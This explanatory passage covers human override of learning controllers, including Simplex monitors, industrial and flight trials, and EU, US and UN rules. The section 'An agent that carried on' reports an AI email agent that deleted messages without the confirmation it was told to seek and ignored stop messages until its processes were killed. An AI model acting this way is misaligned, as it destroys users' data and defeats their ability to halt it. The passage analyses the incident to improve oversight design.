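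The calculation uses only the most the learner could do in half a second, so it doesn't depend on how the learner makes decisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers therefore don't have to prove safety again when the complex controller changes. This makes monitors especially useful for a controller that changes daily.

The proof does depend on the monitor's model of the car. If the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 54 metres needs 67 metres to stop, and hits the wall at about 31 km/h. The monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but the assumed braking rate is wrong. The designers could assume wet brakes all the time, but the learner would then have to give up control 84 metres from the wall even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the estimate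 of where the fallback can still recover as the main constraint on Simplex, because a switching rule can't be better than that estimate. Its method adjusts the estimate to current conditions while the system runs.

The fallback and the decision module must also run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it could fail if all three parts share a computer that crashes. A second copy of the same neural network makes a poor fallback, since both copies can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a different algorithm or kind of sensor.

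Some plants need a fallback too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the fallback's plans while the system runs. The decision module accepts a new sequence of commands only if it passes the check, and otherwise continues with the last sequence that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

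A monitor that checks only the present state can act too late, as simulations of NASA's F-15 showed. Engineers simulated a fault in which the neural network suddenly commanded the aircraft to pitch up as far as it could. A monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the floating limiter, which reacts to a command that keeps moving fast in one direction, held the peak to about 2.3 g. The limiter could also be too sensitive. In a few simulated runs with the most severe damage, it disengaged the network almost as soon as the network came on, when the aircraft most needed help.

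### Controlling when the system changes

As soon as the floating limiter began to slow a network command, it also signaled the network to stop learning, which kept the network from learning from suspect commands. The limiter disengaged the network only if the slowing continued for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw.

A pause in learning has to cover every process through which experience can change the system. A controller that trains overnight on the day's records will still learn from an afternoon override if the override is in those records, even if learning was paused at the time. The system has to mark the override in its log so that the training program can leave it out or an engineer can decide what the controller should learn from it.

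Keeping old versions lets people undo bad training, but restoring the weights may not be enough. Suppose a controller retrains every night on all its records, and something in Monday's data makes it behave badly on Tuesday. An engineer can put Monday's weights back on Tuesday morning, but that night's training will use the same records and probably produce the same fault. The engineer also has to remove the bad records or stop the retraining. An old version may also be wrong for the plant if someone has replaced a pump since its approval.

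It is better to catch a bad change before it takes effect. Luo and colleagues found that early versions of their network predicted energy use accurately while ignoring the settings they were supposed to choose. The fixed rules had rarely varied those settings, so the network could predict well from the other readings alone, and a standard accuracy test didn't reveal the fault. The engineers wrote dozens of more specific tests, such as changing a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what experts expected. The combined score from these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

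### Google's cooling systems

Google's data centres were an early large test of these methods. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends them to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discards settings for which confidence is low and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre, where a local controller checks them against its own safety limits before carrying them out.

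Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the local controller then returns smoothly to its fixed rules. The controller also switches back automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. This design is close to Simplex, with the local rules as the fallback.

The energy saving, measured against the data centres' past performance, rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The system was therefore learning while in service, but they don't state how often the networks were retrained, and they don't separate the effect of learning from other changes over those months. When Luo and colleagues saw savings grow in a similar way, they listed software fixes and cooler weather as possible causes alongside the extra data.

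Luo and colleagues' learner, which used a similar algorithm, clearly did learn in service. It retrained every day on data up to that day, and 5% of its choices were experiments. In three-month trials, it used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. These comparisons are more convincing than the one with past performance because the learner and the rules ran the plant on alternate days.

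The trials also showed a weakness of monitors, which enforce only the limits that someone has written down. The learner had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. The building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits they listed contradicted each other and left the learner with no permitted action, so control went back to the rules.

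### A chemical plant in Japan

A reinforcement learner has controlled two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* calls the software "self-learning", but it did its learning on a simulator before it controlled the real plant.

Engineers compared the trained controller's choices with past and live data from the column. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency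 shut-off equipment. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. After about a year, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control.

The controller was trained and then frozen. It has changed only when engineers installed a new version, as they did after a maintenance shutdown in April 2022. Its results therefore support careful testing before use, but they don't show that a controller can safely learn on a live chemical plant. Freezing the controller also makes a bad update easy to reverse. Staff told Yokogawa that if the next version doesn't work, they can go straight back to the current one.

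Operators could stop the AI at any time, but during the 35 days several phoned their manager to ask whether they were allowed to. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nothing went wrong, but in an emergency the call would have delayed the override. Managers can prevent that delay by telling operators in advance that they don't need permission.

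### Learned controllers in flight

The networks on NASA's F-15 learned in flight. One pilot noticed the handling improve after about 30 seconds of formation flying with a jammed tail surface, and Bomben and colleagues found that the networks' weights had changed significantly at about that time. But the networks made pilot-induced oscillations more likely in both pitch and roll.

In the best-known recent tests, held in 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, under AI control in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI with a switch, but Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

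The X-62A also has an automatic monitor from the 1990s that checks more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the monitor disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that when this happens, things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. Safety pilots have to learn to wait, because grabbing the controls in that first moment might interfere with the recovery.

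According to published accounts, the X-62A's AI learned between flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said teams trained it in simulation, updated it with flight data and could fly the new version within hours. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The engineers could work this fast because they did not change the old monitor.

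### When stopping isn't safe

NASA's F-15 was unstable unless a computer kept adjusting its small forward wings, so another working controller had to take over whenever the neural networks were disengaged.

Even that change could be rough, so the F-15's pilots insisted that disengaging the networks must not jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. They also flew further than usual from other aircraft in formation, in case the networks disengaged unexpectedly. NASA ruled out testing the networks on more severe simulated damage, because a sudden return to the ordinary controls would have disturbed the aircraft too much.

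A fallback can also get worse from lack of use. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never managed the two valves, so if someone stops the AI, a person has to take over. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes. After four years of automation they may be badly out of practice, and newer staff may never have done the job. Regular manual shifts would preserve the skill and test the selector, but would use more steam. The cooling trials avoided this problem because the fixed rules ran the plant every other day, so any fault in them would soon have appeared.

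### An agent that carried on

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a message in which she told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host".

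Yue said this happened because her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. Agents handle this by compacting, or replacing earlier text with a shorter version, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent lost the instruction to ask first this way. Yue wasn't certain of the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but told another user that she might have missed one.

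OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. The accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but these are enough to establish that the messages failed to stop the agent and ending the processes worked.

Compaction explains the missing instruction but not why the agent ignored her later messages. The instruction and the messages could work only if the agent's software handled them correctly, while ending the processes didn't depend on that. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but another compaction could remove the promise too.

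Yue could have had a better override if she had been able to withdraw the agent's access at the email service. The service would then have refused every deletion, whatever the agent was doing and whichever computer it was running on. If the agent's account had let it read and sort messages but not delete them, she would not have needed to react quickly. Cutting off access suits an inbox because stopping the sorting halfway does no harm. An agent moving money between accounts or running a cooling system could leave the job in a worse state than before if it were cut off partway, so it needs a fallback that can finish the job or undo it.

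## What laws and safety standards require

Regulators usually test a product once and approve the version they tested. This works for a fixed controller, and for one that was trained and then frozen, although the frozen one is harder to check. A learning controller may have changed a great deal by the time someone needs to override it. Aviation authorities mostly exclude learning controllers for now, the US medical regulator approves some changes in advance, and EU machinery law allows learning if it can't create a hazard. The rules on overriding are often separate from the rules on learning, and few cover overriding a controller that learns.

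### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. This is almost the same distinction as in the workbench test at the start of this subject.

Manufacturers must show that a learned control system is safe before anyone flies with it, and again for each retrained version, which limits how often they can update it. Even one approval is difficult because engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for thousands of network weights.

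A learning system has no final version to approve, so a regulator would have to approve the learning process itself. The FAA treats how to do this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with constant monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA's roadmap contains no new rule on overriding. The agency holds that its existing human-factors rules should cover problems between pilots and automation, unless AI adds a risk that other automation doesn't have. Those rules already require airliners to have an autopilot quick-disconnect on each pilot's control wheel. They also require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.

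A controller that changes while a pilot is overriding it may well fall under the exception. In NASA's F/A-18 tests, a pilot's own quick corrections weakened the effect of the stick. Such a response is hard to call predictable, even though the pilot could always intervene.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI partly by whether a person can override it. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team. At Level 3 the AI decides and acts by itself. A person can still override it at Level 3A, but not at Level 3B. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for models that are frozen when EASA approves them. EASA's first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, also starts with Levels 1 and 2.

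EASA doesn't assume that every system needs an override. A Level 3B system could be useful if both pilots lost consciousness, for example. But for now its detailed guidance covers only systems that leave a person in charge and don't learn in flight.

### Medical devices

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. Most AI devices it had authorised by then were locked. But manufacturers might need a new authorisation each time they improved a locked device.

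In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make planned changes to a medical device without another application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not allow the release of a version that finds only 94%, or of one that also looks for tumours.

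The guidance doesn't rule out continuous learning. A plan has to specify whether a person or the software will install each change, and whether every device will get the same change or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. But the manufacturer still has to describe the changes and their tests beforehand. This requirement suits a controller that adjusts a few numbers within known limits much better than one that might learn an entirely new strategy.

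A device can also learn while in use if the learning is part of the design that the FDA reviews. The iLet insulin system, which the FDA cleared in 2023, adapts its doses to each user in this way.

The plan controls changes but doesn't by itself require an override. A plan that tested only the software's accuracy would also allow the kind of update that Bansal and colleagues studied, which is more accurate but makes people and software perform worse together. The FDA expects manufacturers to tell users what has changed, which helps, but users may also need practice.

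European regulators were stricter at first. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) reported from its authors' experience that EU regulators favoured locking self-learning software, and criticised this for severely limiting what machine learning could do.

### Factory machines

Older industrial safety standards allowed little use of machine learning. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, doesn't recommend using AI to correct faults, because such a system reconfigures itself while it runs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concluded that machine learning could not meet the standard directly and needed new safety concepts.

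The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, allows for machines that learn. It replaces a directive from 2006 and becomes binding on 20 January 2027, according to *Standards and Safety* (2026). It covers industrial robots and much other machinery, but not aircraft or most household appliances, so it does not apply to a learning thermostat.

Annex I lists the products that need the strictest checks. Points 5 and 6 of Part A cover safety components and systems built into machines that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" using machine learning. A robot's navigation software might learn without falling under these points, but a system that learns when to stop the robot for a person would be covered. An independent body, not just the manufacturer, has to assess such a system.

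Section 1.2.1 of Annex III forbids changes to a control system's settings or rules, whether made by the machine or an operator, if they could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct it to keep it safe.

The ban on hazardous changes also covers what a machine learns from overrides. If an operator's corrections teach a robot arm a dangerous movement, that is a hazardous change to its rules, even if each correction was reasonable. The manufacturer therefore has to consider what the robot could learn from being overridden. None of the other rules described here covers this so directly.

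A designer can meet some of these requirements without understanding everything the machine has learned. For example, a run-time monitor can keep a robot arm inside a fixed area regardless of the commands its network sends. It is much harder to show that no change in the arm's behaviour inside that area could be hazardous, because it could still learn to move faster when someone is standing there.

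The requirement for correction is vaguer because it doesn't specify who must be able to correct the machine or how quickly. An operator at the controls could satisfy it, but so might a technician who reinstalls an earlier version of the software, which would be too slow to stop the machine from crushing someone's arm.

Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, or impede the stopping of its moving parts. Section 1.2.4.3 requires an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A learning controller that could delay a stop command or fail to carry it out would break these rules.

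Hand-held and hand-guided machines don't need an emergency stop, and neither does a machine on which one wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. The second exception is sensible, but comparing the machine's stopping times leaves out the time a person needs to notice the danger and reach the button.

After an accident, investigators also need to find out what the machine had learned. The regulation requires manufacturers to enable a log of interventions and uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. A controller that changes a little every day could have hundreds of states between two uploads, so the version log alone wouldn't show which one caused the accident.

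### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". This matters to manufacturers because most neural networks in machines stop learning before the machines go on sale.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term also covers frozen networks. It reads the regulation as covering any learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place, because such behaviour is hard to predict. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the regulation gives the reading some support. Recital 54, in the introduction that explains the law's purpose, justifies the strict checks by citing the systems' data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen network can have.

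Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, takes the opposite view, that fully trained AI falls outside points 5 and 6. Zoder, who represented Austria when the EU drafted the 2006 directive, cites recital 55, which exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

A frozen network fits the first half of the exemption better than the second, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. Gorenflos López (2025) similarly says in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, that the recital describes two extremes with many possible gradations between them.

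The narrow reading fits the wording better. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes little sense for a network that will never change. If every trained network counted as self-evolving, there would also be hardly any need for the regulation to specify that the self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning.

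The broad reading fits the purpose better, since a neural network can be a poor safety device even after it has stopped learning. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, explains that classical methods can't rigorously prove an AI system safe. Such systems are fundamentally deterministic, but tiny changes in conditions can make their behaviour look random to an observer.

Even under the narrow reading, a manufacturer of a frozen network that detects people would probably still face extra checks, because Part B of Annex I separately lists devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions. The manufacturer could avoid an independent assessment by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Few such standards exist for neural networks, so many manufacturers may need the assessment anyway.

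The European Commission's official guide could help settle the matter, although it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but not the chapter on AI safety functions, because the editors had not yet agreed on it. Manufacturers still had no official answer on 11 November, ten weeks before the law was due to apply.

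Some manufacturers had expected this. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked to postpone points 5 and 6 by at least 24 months because their meaning was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that a delay would increase uncertainty and leave high-risk machines without an independent check. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

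There is less disagreement about controllers that keep learning. DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, has a testing principle that continuously learning systems must have no dangerous influence on safety functions. An easy way to follow it is to let the learning system run the machine but give it no control over the emergency stop or the guards.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes learning in use optional, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm. The Act therefore covers a frozen network, but its introduction excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, such as an ordinary thermostat or cruise control.

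It is harder to say whether the AI Act covers a self-tuning controller. The controller learns in use, but people wrote both its control formula and the rule that adjusts its gains. The European Commission also excludes some established optimisation methods, even when they adjust themselves. So the Act might exclude one of the oldest kinds of learning controller while covering a neural network that never changes. The Act's definition of AI, written mainly to decide which software needs regulating, is a poor guide to whether an override will work the same way from one month to the next.

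The Act's strict duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in gas and heating networks. Article 14 requires the provider to build these systems so that their overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The safe-state requirement is useful for plants that need constant control.

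Article 15 requires developers of systems that go on learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, a heating controller that always keeps one room cold may record few visits there and then treat the room as unneeded. Because the article is about the system's own outputs, it doesn't clearly cover the other loop, in which a person's override causes the system to learn the wrong thing.

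Article 43 resembles the FDA's approach. A change to a learning system doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes line by line. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law was published on 24 July, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's reasons for the delay were late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

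The omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, so Articles 14 and 15 will not apply to factory robots. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, a learning robot will need an emergency stop, but its manufacturer won't have to meet any requirement quite like Article 14. Aircraft and cars were already outside the Act's direct scope because they have their own safety laws.

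Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* collected reactions to the deal in May. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the deal created "dangerous loopholes", while the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery. VDMA had wanted machinery moved, but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could cause more confusion than it removed.

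The omnibus requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so BEUC's worry may turn out to be mostly about delay. The move could also avoid conflicting rules, since engineers already design a robot's emergency stop under the Machinery Regulation and a second set of override rules could contradict the first. Much depends on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

The dispute over frozen networks could affect these requirements too. An AI safety component counts as high-risk under the Act only if the product needs an independent assessment. If a frozen network isn't self-evolving, its manufacturer may be able to argue that the new requirements don't apply to it either.

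### Cars

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible and must be able to override the system at any time. The car must also monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if not. The two BlueCruise crashes in the United States show that safety depends heavily on the details of such monitoring.

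Regulation 157 covers systems that let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. If the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins stopping, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, so it has to detect most problems well ahead or deal with them itself.

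Regulation 157 also lets the system reduce or ignore a driver's input only if that input would cause an imminent collision. This protects a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel, but a false detection could block a correct override, as one did on the Qantas flight.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving. Manufacturers would have to show, through a documented safety case, tests and monitoring on the road, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard makes sense for vehicles without a driver's seat, because nobody inside can take over and the vehicle has to reach a safe stop without help.

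None of these regulations distinguishes between fixed and learning controllers. Authorities approve a type of vehicle, and UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects that approval. This works for updates from the manufacturer. A car that changed its own braking every night would be very hard to fit into this system, because each car would soon differ from the approved type.

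### When nobody can use the override

Some of these rules require an override but don't require a test of whether a person could use it in time. The Machinery Regulation requires a quickly accessible emergency stop but sets no limit on how long a person may take to notice the danger and press the button. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and a worker needs 1.5 seconds to reach the stop. The arm travels 1.5 metres before it starts to slow down, and the machine could still comply with the rule on emergency stops. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a way to intervene, suited to the risk, but doesn't require measuring how quickly people manage it.

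The legal scholar Ben Green criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame from its makers to the person supervising it. Green was writing about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, where an official usually has minutes or days to think, so the objection is stronger when a machine's supervisor has only two seconds.

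The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop only as a backup to other safety measures. In the example above, a fence or a sensor should stop the arm before anyone needs the button. The regulation also requires designers to avoid work that involves long periods of concentrated monitoring, and to make self-evolving machines communicate what they are about to do. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system, and that the organisations using it choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

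This answer is convincing for machinery, where engineers can test a fence or a sensor without involving a person. It is weaker for the AI Act, because knowing about overreliance doesn't make a person react faster, and training fades if the person rarely has to step in. Regulation 157 solves this better by giving the driver a minimum time to respond and requiring the car to cope if the driver does nothing. Other regulators could likewise require manufacturers to measure how long ordinary users take to override a system, and to add an automatic fallback wherever slower users would be too late. For a learning controller, manufacturers would have to repeat the measurement after its behaviour changed.

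| Rule | Line drawn | Learning in use | Override required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | "Learned" or "learning" AI | A research topic, with no general method of approval | Under existing cockpit rules |
| EASA Issue 02 | Frozen at approval or not | Outside the guidance | Depends on the level; none at Level 3B |
| FDA change plans | Changes inside or outside the authorised plan | Allowed if planned and tested in advance | Not by the plan itself |
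| Machinery Regulation | "Self-evolving" or not, without a definition | Allowed if it can't create a hazard; independent assessment for safety functions | Emergency stop, with two exceptions; correction possible at all times |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Inference or rules written only by people | Allowed, with controls on feedback loops | Overriding outputs and stopping safely, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
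| UN Regulation 171 | None based on learning | No specific provision; approval covers a vehicle type | By the driver at any time |
| UN Regulation 157 | None based on learning | No specific provision; approval covers a vehicle type | By the driver, unless the input would cause an imminent collision |
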